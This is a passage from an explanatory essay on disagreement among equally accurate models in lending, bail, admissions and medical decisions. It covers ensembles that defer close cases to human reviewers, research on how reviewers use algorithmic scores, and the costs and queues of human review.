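| Taiwan, logistic regression | 18–21% | 17–20% | 2–3% | 18–21% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan, decision trees | 27–29% | 10–11% | 57–60% | 15–18% | 7–8% |
| Taiwan, random forests | 21–23% | 12–14% | 24–28% | 16–18% | 4–5% |

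The one-stage ensembles were wrong much less often about the cases they decided, mostly because they deferred the hardest ones to somebody else. In a separate task, predicting from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the deferred cases, compared with 8% of the cases the ensemble decided. For the COMPAS forests, the table implies that a single model would have been wrong about nearly half of the people the ensemble deferred.

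For 1,000 COMPAS defendants, a single forest would make about 366 mistakes. The one-stage ensemble would make about 110 and send about 540 people to a reviewer. The two-stage ensemble would send about 110 people, a fifth as many, but would make about 280 mistakes on the rest.

The deferral rate depends as much on the type of model as on the people being assessed. Among the same Taiwanese customers, an ensemble of logistic regressions flagged 2% or 3% of cases as ambiguous, while an ensemble of decision trees flagged nearly 60%. Changing a few training cases alters a decision tree a lot but a logistic regression very little. A bank could therefore cut its deferral rate from more than half to almost nothing by switching from decision trees to logistic regression, even with no new information about its customers.

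Individual models trained on the same data had very different error rates for different groups, but combining them also largely cancelled out these differences. Cooper and colleagues found only small gaps between groups in almost every task, though they used none of the usual techniques for making models fairer. An exception was predicting who earned more than $50,000, where the one-stage ensemble of random forests deferred 28% of men and 11% of women. With two stages, the rates fell to about 5% and 2%.

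### When a vote is enough

Some disagreements between models need no reviewer, because the majority is reliably right. In the toy example from Marx and colleagues, three of the four linear models are right about each of the 100 people, so a majority vote gets all 100 correct. The procedure with a threshold of 0.75 would still defer all 100, because a three-to-one vote gives a self-consistency of only 0.5.

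Real models seldom divide their mistakes so neatly, but the example shows that a split vote does not necessarily mean the majority is unreliable. Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson used this distinction in selective ensembles, a method they published in 2022. The method trains models from different random starting points and applies a statistical test to their votes. If the majority is larger than chance could plausibly produce from an even split, the ensemble follows it. Otherwise, it abstains. The method aims to make it rare for another ensemble built the same way to give the opposite answer.

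The required majority depends on how many models vote. At the usual 5% level, nine out of ten models must agree. With 101 models, 61 are enough, although a vote of 61 to 40 has a self-consistency of only 0.52. With thousands of models, almost any lead would pass. Cooper and colleagues object that the method therefore doesn't remove the arbitrariness that concerns them. Selective ensembles do make the final answer repeatable, so Dina would get the same result if the bank rebuilt its system next month. That addresses a complaint about inconsistency, but not a complaint that the bank refused her when its models were closely divided.

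### How many models are needed

Few organisations will want to run 101 models on every case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks with a simpler rule, under which the ensemble answers only if all its members agree. This generally made the answers more accurate and more stable but left more cases undecided. The researchers concluded that as few as five networks bring a substantial improvement. Breast ultrasound was an exception. For two of the four types of network, ensembles of ten agreed with each other slightly less often than single networks did, even on the images that both ensembles decided.

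Demanding unanimity has an awkward effect, because the same case can pass or fail depending on the size of the ensemble. If the models come at random from a large pool, simple probability gives the chance that the system will defer a case:

| How the whole pool splits on the case | Two models | Five models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 80% to 20% | 32% | 67% | 89% |
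| 95% to 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |

Dina's bank, with its two models, would miss half of the applicants whose result is a pure toss-up. Ten models would catch nearly all of them, but would also defer 40% of the applicants on whom 95% of all models agree. A bank with ten models would do better to accept a nine-to-one vote than to require unanimity.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) scores each case using the models' probabilities instead of their votes. The score is the distance between the ensemble's average probability and 50%, minus the average amount by which the models' answers move under small random changes to the input. The system defers the case if the score falls below a threshold.

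If a third model gave Dina 60%, her average would be (38 + 64 + 60) ÷ 3 = 54%, which is 0.04 from the midpoint. If slight changes to her file moved the models' answers by 0.03 on average, her score would be 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, and she would almost certainly go to a reviewer. An applicant with an average of 90% and the same 0.03 movement would score 0.37.

The researchers tested this on language models much older and smaller than the ones companies use today. In one task, versions of BERT, released in 2018, judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The researchers trained 100 versions with similar accuracy, drew 500 random ensembles of each size from them, and measured how many of each ensemble's mistakes escaped review.

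| Number of models | Share of mistakes that no reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% |
| 3 | About 25% |
| 100 | About 15% |

The share of all cases that were both wrong and unreviewed fell mostly between three and ten models, so a bank could get much of the benefit without training a hundred. But the threshold allowed the system to send reviewers up to 15 percentage points more cases than the ensemble got wrong, which, with an error rate of about 17%, could be nearly a third of all cases. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right.

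Banerjee and colleagues prove that a small ensemble's scores quickly approach those of the full pool as the number of models in the ensemble grows. The guarantee covers only cases that are already stable across the full pool and for which every model's score is close to the average. It does not apply to someone like Dina, whose two scores are 26 points apart, and two small ensembles drawn from the same pool could still treat her differently.

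### When models agree and are wrong

Voting among models can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Cooper and colleagues found that all of their models were wrong about some people in both the COMPAS and the census data. In the medical study's X-ray results, ensembles reduced disagreement, but the networks still shared certain mistakes.

Models can agree with one another and still often be wrong, as logistic regression shows most clearly. When 101 logistic regressions predicted Californians' incomes from census data, they agreed so often that the ensemble deferred only about 1% of people. It was wrong about 21% to 22% of the rest, hardly better than a single model. Random forests on the same data deferred about a third of people and were wrong about only 10% of the others. A bank that chose its method for the low deferral rate would have picked the one whose agreement was the least reliable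 sign of accuracy.

Comparing models' disagreement rate with their error rate gives a rough idea of how many mistakes they share. In theory, two separately trained models in a well-calibrated ensemble disagree about as often as each is wrong. But when all the models misjudge the same person, each makes an error and no two disagree, so a disagreement rate well below the error rate suggests shared mistakes.

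| Task and type of model | Average error of one model | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, COMPAS (random forests) | 36.6% | 27.0% |
| Income above $50,000 (random forests) | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Breast ultrasound (one type of neural network) | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Retinal scans (another type) | 8.6% | 4.1% |

For breast ultrasounds, the disagreement rate nearly matches the error rate, so disagreement is a fairly good warning of error. For retinal scans, the disagreement rate is only half the error rate, so a system that deferred disputed scans would miss many of the mistakes. Dina's bank could compare the two rates only for people who received a loan.

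Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' answers are strongly correlated even when they are wrong. If three employers use three different models to screen applications, the same qualified person may fail all three. An employer that combined the three models would see a unanimous vote and conclude the case was clear.

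### What an average conceals

An ensemble can also make a close case look settled by replacing conflicting answers with one. If Dina's bank averaged its two models, her scores of 38% and 64% would become 51%, and she would get the loan. Carl and Ewa would also get loans, with averages of 52.5% and 50%, and neither would repay. The average is right about five of the eight applicants in the original table, the same number as either model alone.

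Meyer and colleagues similarly object that ensembles often add little accuracy in decisions about people, while hiding the models' disagreement makes the system harder to challenge. Averaging helped Dina, but Finn, with 35% and 58%, ends up at 46.5% and is refused. He would not learn from his refusal letter that a model as good as any the bank has would have approved him. The refusal happens to be right, but neither he nor the bank can know that.

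This is mainly a record-keeping problem. The bank could store each model's score or the vote split with the final decision, and show it to anyone who reviews an appeal. Marx and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report multiplicity, as they already do error rates. An ensemble that refers close cases to a person is also less open to the objection than one that always answers, because it reveals at least some of the disagreement.

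### Better models, more records or new facts

Sometimes the models disagree because they are all of an unsuitable type. In the toy example, linear models cannot express the pattern, but a decision tree that splits on one feature and then the other classifies all 100 people correctly. Using the tree removes the ambiguity without a vote among models.

The medical study found a smaller effect of the same kind. The researchers replaced a small neural network with one nearly four times as large and trained 50 copies of each. For retinal scans, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. For breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose by 4.4 points and unanimous agreement by 12.8 points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, overall agreement barely changed, but about 5% of the X-rays moved from unanimous to disputed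 or the other way. A hospital that upgrades its model therefore has to work out again which patients need a second look, even if the average figures stay the same.

The larger, more accurate networks disagreed about some scans that all 50 small networks had misread, so a system that sends disagreements to human reviewers would now catch those errors. They also disagreed about some scans that the small networks had all read correctly, which adds to the reviewers' work.

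More records of the same kind may help less. Cooper and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement came from small datasets, since most research datasets in this field have fewer than 25,000 cases. But the random forests that deferred decisions on a third of Californians came from one of their large-scale tests. Extra cases reduce the disagreement that comes from chance in the sample, but they don't supply facts that are missing from every record.

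Dina's foreign credit history, for example, is missing from the bank's files. The bank could train 101 models on those files, and they might split 55 to 45 on her application or refuse her unanimously. Either way, the bank wouldn't learn from the vote whether she had repaid her debts before she moved. If the bank added foreign credit records to its data, the models might agree on her for a good reason, and then the bank wouldn't need the vote or the review.

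## Whether people decide the ambiguous cases better

When its two models disagree about Dina, the bank can pay a loan officer $40 to decide. This can improve the decision if the officer obtains facts the models lack, such as Dina's foreign credit record, or if she reads the same file better than the models do. If she does neither, her answer is as arbitrary as the bank's choice of model, because another officer might decide the opposite.

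The difference matters a great deal for the budget. Suppose the models disagree so much about 100 applicants that each model gets 50 wrong. Reviewing all 100 costs $4,000. If the officer also gets 50 wrong, that money is wasted. If she reads the files better than the models and gets 40 wrong, she prevents ten mistakes, worth $8,000 at the earlier figure of $800 each. If new documents help her get only 15 wrong, she prevents 35 mistakes, worth $28,000.

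### An experiment in college admissions

A human decision can also pass on the model's arbitrariness. An officer might refuse Dina after seeing 38% but would have approved her after seeing 64%. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using real admissions decisions from the 2021–22 cycle at a highly selective American university.

The university had made standardised tests optional and was receiving more applications, so it gave its admissions officers a score to help them decide which files needed attention first. The researchers used the same method to train two models to predict whether the university would admit someone, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on those from the previous two years. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 by which tenth of the ranking they fell into. For each of 19,545 applications,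 the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

The two models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, most often to those in the middle of the ranking. If officers relied on the scores, these applicants should have done better when the officers happened to see the higher of their two scores.

| Which model gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted if officers saw the higher score | Admitted if officers saw the lower score |
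|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The overall difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. For example, when Model 2's score was five places higher, officers admitted 4.7% of the applicants for whom they saw the lower score and none of those for whom they saw the higher one. Each group had only about 125 people, so this result is probably due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if officers followed the scores.

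The results rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. Officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so even one point would raise a person's chances by about a quarter. The choice of model did not decide who got in, though a lucky score may have helped slightly.

Lee and colleagues could not tell why the scores had so little influence. The officers may have mostly ignored them, or used them but disregarded modest differences. If the officers mostly ignored the scores, applicants were protected from an arbitrary model because the university hardly used it.

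The experiment also does not show whether the officers' own decisions were arbitrary. The researchers did not give the same application to two officers, so an applicant's result may have depended on which officer read it instead of on the model, just as asylum results depend on the judge. They could not check whether the officers chose well either, because no later event shows who deserved a place.

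### When the score comes with a recommendation

The university's officers saw a rough score without advice, and they had recommendation letters that the models did not use. Judges in American bail courts often see both a score and advice on whether to release the defendant, and the advice can strongly affect their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm scored defendants from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended jail for anyone who scored 6. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to jail. Defendants just above and just below such a cutoff can be almost identical, so the judges' decisions reproduced an arbitrary feature of the system.

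Judges in Kentucky received algorithmic bail recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis account of the research, reports that the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that recommendations change the negative consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who follows one may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

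Judges do not always respond this way. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. But the Kentucky result should still concern lenders, because many American banks label doubtful applications "recommended approval" or "recommended decline" before sending them to staff. An officer who sees Dina's file marked "recommended decline" is less likely to judge it independently than one who sees no label.

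### What extra facts are worth

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of facts that only the human reviewer has. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had also seen the history.

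On average, the history moved the radiologists' estimates a modest 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, while the AI's prediction produced no significant gain, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The prediction improved their estimates when it rated the condition very unlikely, but made them worse when it was uncertain.

Radiologists working alone beat the AI in the cases where it was unsure, which is direct evidence for deferring those cases to people. Seeing the AI's answer made the radiologists' judgments worse in these cases because of correlation neglect. They treated the answer as new evidence, even though it came from the X-ray they had just examined. They tended to raise their estimates when someone who allowed for the overlap would typically have lowered them.

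Individual reviewers again differed from the average. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's help, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would. Radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more, according to a 2026 study that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

### Why a few judges beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues also measured whether judges improved on the algorithm when they overruled it. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases, jailing about 12% of the people it would have released and releasing more than half of those it would have jailed.

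A strict judge will see fewer missed hearings and new arrests simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. If she released 800 of 1,000, they compared her results with those of releasing the 800 with the lowest risk scores. As in the New York bail study, cases were assigned more or less at random, which helped the researchers get around the selective labels problem.

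On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendant. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement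 in the results.

The usual reply to poor average results is that an organisation should use its best reviewers. These figures support that, but the best reviewers are hard to identify. The better judges were similar to the others in age, political affiliation and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. A bank would have to compare its officers' decisions with what happened later. To distinguish an officer who is wrong 15% of the time from one who is wrong 20% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 900 decisions with known outcomes from each, which would take many banks years to collect.

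The study provides little evidence about the value of meeting the person, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The court's algorithm was a points score introduced in 2016. A newer model could use the whole report, which often contained the facts that helped the best judges, so judges might compare less well with it.

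### Reviewers who know only what the model knows

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested reviewers with no extra facts or special training. In autumn 2021, they gave 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, nine facts about an American high school student and asked them to predict the student's rank in a national maths test, from 1 to 100. Participants chose to receive an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected nearly identical estimates and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

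Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

| | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the model | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in ranks out of 100 | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Letting people adjust the model's estimates made them more willing to use it but made the final predictions slightly worse. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw, but their changes were poorly targeted. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors, by an average of 11.3 ranks, but only 60% of those with the largest errors, by an average of 9.6 ranks.

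A plausible explanation for this is that the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student from a struggling background with modest ambitions scored near the top of the test, nothing in the profile would have indicated this. A loan officer who rereads only the fields that the bank's model used likewise cannot recognise the model's worst mistakes, though she can still make some of its better answers worse.

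### Automation bias and selective adherence

Even a reviewer who could spot a mistake may fail to act on it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system, either by following its wrong advice or by missing problems it does not flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, cites earlier research that linked this bias to complex tasks and time pressure and found that having to answer to others reduced it.

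Public pressure, however, can make judges follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but the rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

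*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that prison staff in Catalonia disagree with the RisCanvi risk score only 3.2% of the time. Yet fewer than two in ten of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests that staff seldom questioned the score, although they could not have known in advance which of these inmates would not reoffend.

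Automation bias is not inevitable. De-Arteaga and colleagues, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that workers screening calls to a child welfare hotline followed a risk-scoring system less often when the score it displayed was wrong. They did so even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

Reviewers can also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm mainly when it confirms what one already believes about a group. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* introduces their three experiments on selective adherence and automation bias. In the first, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from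 a human expert.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a major scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made officials more careful.

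Selective adherence is especially problematic when models disagree, because the officer can find support for either answer. If the bank showed both of Dina's scores to an officer who distrusts immigrants, he could accept the 38% and dismiss the 64%, and his decision would look as if he had weighed both carefully.

Overrides have widened racial gaps in some places and narrowed them in others. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright in Kentucky, where judges more often replaced the recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. They also cite a 2022 study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers decided which reports to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%.

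### Asking for the human answer first

Asking people for their judgement before showing them the model's is one way to keep it independent. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

| | Judged before seeing the AI's answer | Judged after seeing it |
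|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Seeing the AI's answer first therefore helped people when the answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong. A bank might want to show reviewers the answer in clear cases, where a good model is usually right. The fact-checking experiment found that hiding the answer does little harm in the cases the model defers to people.

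The benefit of judging first did not last once people saw the AI's wrong answer. Those who had judged first could then confirm or change the AI's answer, and only 43.2% of their final answers were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% for people who had seen the AI's answer from the start. Few people fully accepted the wrong answer, but many moved to "medium". A bank that asks an officer for her view first should therefore treat that view as the decision, or require a reason for any later change.

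A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, gave a similar result. When witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI pointed to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. Both experiments used members of the public judging short, partly invented cases, so professional reviewers may behave differently.

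### When oversight protects a bad system

The experiments so far test whether reviewers improve decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring review can do harm even when reviewers change nothing. Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for two controversial American risk tools. All of them called in some way for human oversight of government algorithms, but they rarely cited evidence that people can provide it. Where they discussed research, it was usually to cast doubt on whether people can.

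According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes or judge when to follow it. Green argues that requiring human oversight still lets an agency use an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject as inaccurate or too rigid. The agency can answer any objection by pointing to the reviewer, without fixing the faults. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the reviewer.

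Much of this applies to selective deferral. Suppose critics show that the bank's model underrates immigrants. The bank could reply that an officer reviews every case on which its models disagree. That review would not help immigrants whom all the models wrongly refuse, and it would help the others little if officers mostly repeat the models' errors.

Some later evidence is more favourable to reviewers than Green's survey, including the admissions experiment and the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. But a legal safeguard has to work with the reviewers an agency employs, and most judges in that study made things worse. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their result as an endorsement of human oversight, because they did not test whether the officers corrected the model's mistakes.

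Green's alternative, called institutional oversight, would still allow both algorithms and human review. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights.

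Dina's bank could collect such evidence with a small trial. It could take 200 applications on which its models disagree and give each one to three officers who cannot see the scores. Two officers would get only the file, and the third could also ask the applicant for documents. If the first two often disagreed, their decisions would be as arbitrary as the models'. If they agreed but were no more accurate than a model, reading the file again would waste money. If the third officer was right much more often, the bank should pay for the documents. The 600 reviews would cost about $24,000 at $40 each, and the bank would have to lend to all 200 applicants to learn who repays.

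### Cases that favour a person

The evidence for human review is strongest where a reviewer can learn facts relevant to the outcome that the model lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, in which about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly relied on information outside the algorithm. For instance, an adviser may learn from a conversation that a student has just lost her job, long before it shows in her grades.

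A model's uncertainty is a useful signal if reviewers have already proved better on similar cases, as the radiologists did. For one common finding, airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray if a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If missing the condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer.

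That share depends on the AI, which dates from 2019. A better model would probably leave fewer X-rays on which radiologists have an advantage, just as replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model left far fewer statements worth sending to human fact-checkers. An advantage that comes from knowing facts the model lacks can last longer, but it also shrinks if the organisation gives the model those facts.

People have a different advantage when a decision has no single correct answer. A university admitting students has to weigh talent, hardship and its own needs. A model trained on past admissions can only imitate how earlier officers weighed them, while an officer can apply new priorities and explain them. Officers may still weigh the same factors differently, so the university should have two of them read some of the same files and compare their decisions.

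## When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

Even if officers decide ambiguous cases better than a model does, they can review only a limited number. Deferring cases to them becomes impractical when the reviews cost more than automation saves. It also becomes impractical when cases arrive faster than officers can review them, which can happen long before the reviews become that expensive.

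### When reviews use up the savings

Suppose an organisation decides 100,000 cases a year. A human decision costs $30, so deciding everything by hand would cost $3 million. An automated system costs $1.5 million a year, plus $30 for every case it defers. The two totals are equal when the system defers half of the cases. In general:

break-even deferral rate = 1 − system cost ÷ (number of cases × cost of a human decision)

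| Deferral rate | Cost of reviews | Total cost | Compared with deciding everything by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $330,000 | $1,830,000 | Saves $1,170,000 |
| 44% | $1,320,000 | $2,820,000 | Saves $180,000 |
| 50% | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 | No difference |
| 69.4% | $2,082,000 | $3,582,000 | Costs $582,000 more |

The two widely quoted early estimates of ambiguity are 44% and 69.4%, while a two-stage ensemble of random forests deferred roughly 11% of cases in the COMPAS data. The method an organisation uses to identify ambiguous cases can therefore determine whether automation is worthwhile.

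The number of cases matters too, because the system costs the same however many it handles. At a million cases a year, automation would save money at any deferral rate below 95%. At 50,000 a year, it would save nothing even if it never deferred a case.

The formula also assumes that a deferred case takes no longer than an average one. If the hard cases cost $45 each, the break-even rate falls to 33%, and deferring 44% costs $480,000 more than deciding everything by hand.

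### How a queue gets out of hand

Over 250 working days, 100,000 cases come to 400 a day. If the organisation has six reviewers who each spend just under half an hour on a case, together they can review 100 a day. That is at most 25% of the cases, although the budget would allow 50%.

They cannot comfortably take even 25%. Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms on busy days, and reviewers cannot make up for it with time they spent idle on quiet ones. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a reviewer opens a case, if arrivals and review times both vary at random:

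average wait in days = chance that every reviewer is busy ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

| Deferral rate | Cases arriving per day | Chance that all six are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 52% | 12 minutes |
| 22.5% | 90 | 74% | 36 minutes |
| 23.75% | 95 | 87% | 1.4 hours |
| 24.75% | 99 | 97% | Nearly a full working day |
| 27.5% | 110 | – | Keeps growing |

At 110 cases a day, the backlog grows by 10 every day. After a year, 2,500 cases are waiting, and a new case waits 25 days for review. At a deferral rate of 44%, the backlog after a year would be 19,000 cases.

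At 80 cases a day, the six reviewers have nothing to do for a fifth of their time, but removing one of them would raise the average wait from 12 minutes to more than two hours.

### What gives way

When 110 cases arrive each day and reviewers can clear only 100, the organisation can let people wait, spend less time on each case, or leave ten cases a day to the model. Applicants notice a long wait but cannot see how long an officer spent on their file, so review time is the easiest thing to cut without their noticing. To keep up with a 44% deferral rate, the six reviewers would have to spend 16 minutes on each case instead of 29. At 69.4%, they would have about ten minutes per case, compared with the 40 minutes that the proper review of Dina's application took.

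Hurrying can also create more work. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of teams that use AI to prepare their work, accounts for cases that fail and return to the same queue. If 90 new cases arrive each day and 15% of decisions go back for correction, the total load is 90 ÷ 0.85, or about 106 cases a day. A team that can handle 100 a day would fall behind, even though it can handle more than the number of new cases.

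The same paper shows that AI assistance can reduce the average time a person spends on a task and still lengthen the average wait. Suppose one reviewer gets a new case every 40 minutes on average, and each takes 30 minutes. With an AI draft to check, 90% of cases take only 10 minutes, but the other 10% take 150 because the draft is badly wrong and has to be fixed. The average review time falls to 24 minutes, but the average wait rises from 45 minutes to 73 because the cases behind a long one have to wait for it to finish. If the reviewer had already been overloaded, however, the lower average review time would have mattered more, since without it the queue would have kept growing.

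Leaving more cases to the model may be the most sensible response, because a review that is worthwhile on a quiet day may not be on a busy one. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts a fixed fee for each case sent to a person, plus a cost of delay that rises at least in proportion to the number of people waiting. Dina's bank can add the cost of delay to its earlier rule, which sends a case to an officer if the model's chance of error exceeds 0.20. If sending one more case causes $80 worth of delay, a tenth of the cost of an error, the threshold rises by 0.10 to 0.30.

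### Adjusting automation to the queue

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, worked out how to make such adjustments without knowing in advance which cases the machine or the person handles well. In their model, customer requests arrive one at a time. A chatbot may try each request first, at a cost, and any request it does not resolve joins a queue for a human agent, with a separate queue for each type of request.

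People can keep up only if the work the chatbot leaves behind fits into the time they have:

sum over all types of λ(1 − *p*) ÷ μ ≤ 1

Here λ is the share of requests of a given type, *p* is the chance that the chatbot resolves one, and μ is the chance that the agent finishes one in a single time slot. In the main simulation, which has five types of request, the sum is 0.68 if the chatbot tries every request and 2.5 if it tries none. At 2.5, the agent would need two and a half times the available hours.

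The method switches the chatbot on for a type of request when the product of three numbers exceeds a threshold: the length of the queue for that type, the chatbot's estimated chance of success, and the harm of leaving such a request unresolved. The agent works on the queue with the highest product of length, harm and estimated speed. When estimates rest on few examples, the method uses the optimistic end of the plausible range, so that it tries uncertain options often enough to learn how well they work.

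Montanari and colleagues prove that their method's extra loss, compared with a policy given all the chances from the start, grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of requests, so it a little more than doubles when there are four times as many requests. In simulations of 10,000 requests, averaged over 100 runs, their method beat three simpler policies, including one that always used the chatbot and one that never did.

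All the data were artificial, and the chatbot either resolved a request or visibly failed. A lending model gives every applicant an answer, with no visible sign when it is wrong. If Dina's bank relied on its model more when the queue was long, whether a person reviewed her application would depend partly on how many other people had applied that week. That is arbitrary too, though the bank could at least publish the rule.

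### Reviewers who get tired

A team with the capacity to review 100 cases a day may still decide the last 20 badly. The system described earlier tracks how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats fatigue as something the system itself causes, since every case the system defers tires the reviewer slightly before the next.

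Their simulated reviewers improve for the first few cases and then decline along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(cases done − midpoint)))

In one example, the reviewer's accuracy peaks at 95% and can fall to 50%, with *k* = 0.09. If the midpoint comes at 50 cases, the reviewer is right 92% of the time after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80. The system learns by trial and error which cases to defer at each stage, and a penalty keeps the number of deferred cases close to a chosen workload. For instance, the system can avoid deferring a moderately hard case early on so that the reviewer is fresh for a harder one later.

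The researchers compared it with four methods that assume reviewers never tire, using four sets of images. Each score is the average accuracy over all possible splits of the work, from people deciding everything to the AI deciding everything.

| Images | Fatigue-aware method | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Emotions in photographs | 64.4 | 63.3 |
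| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

On the everyday objects, with fatigue patterns it had not specifically trained for, the system led by 2.5 points when reviewers stayed accurate throughout and by more than four points when they tired.

Zhang and colleagues also used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. Their method again did best. But the reviewers in every test were simulated, on the assumptions that they never recovered during a session and that every case tired them equally. The second assumption is doubtful for selective deferral, because a system that handles the easy cases leaves people with only hard ones.

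### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a model can safely ration human attention comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer. It predicts that the load will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

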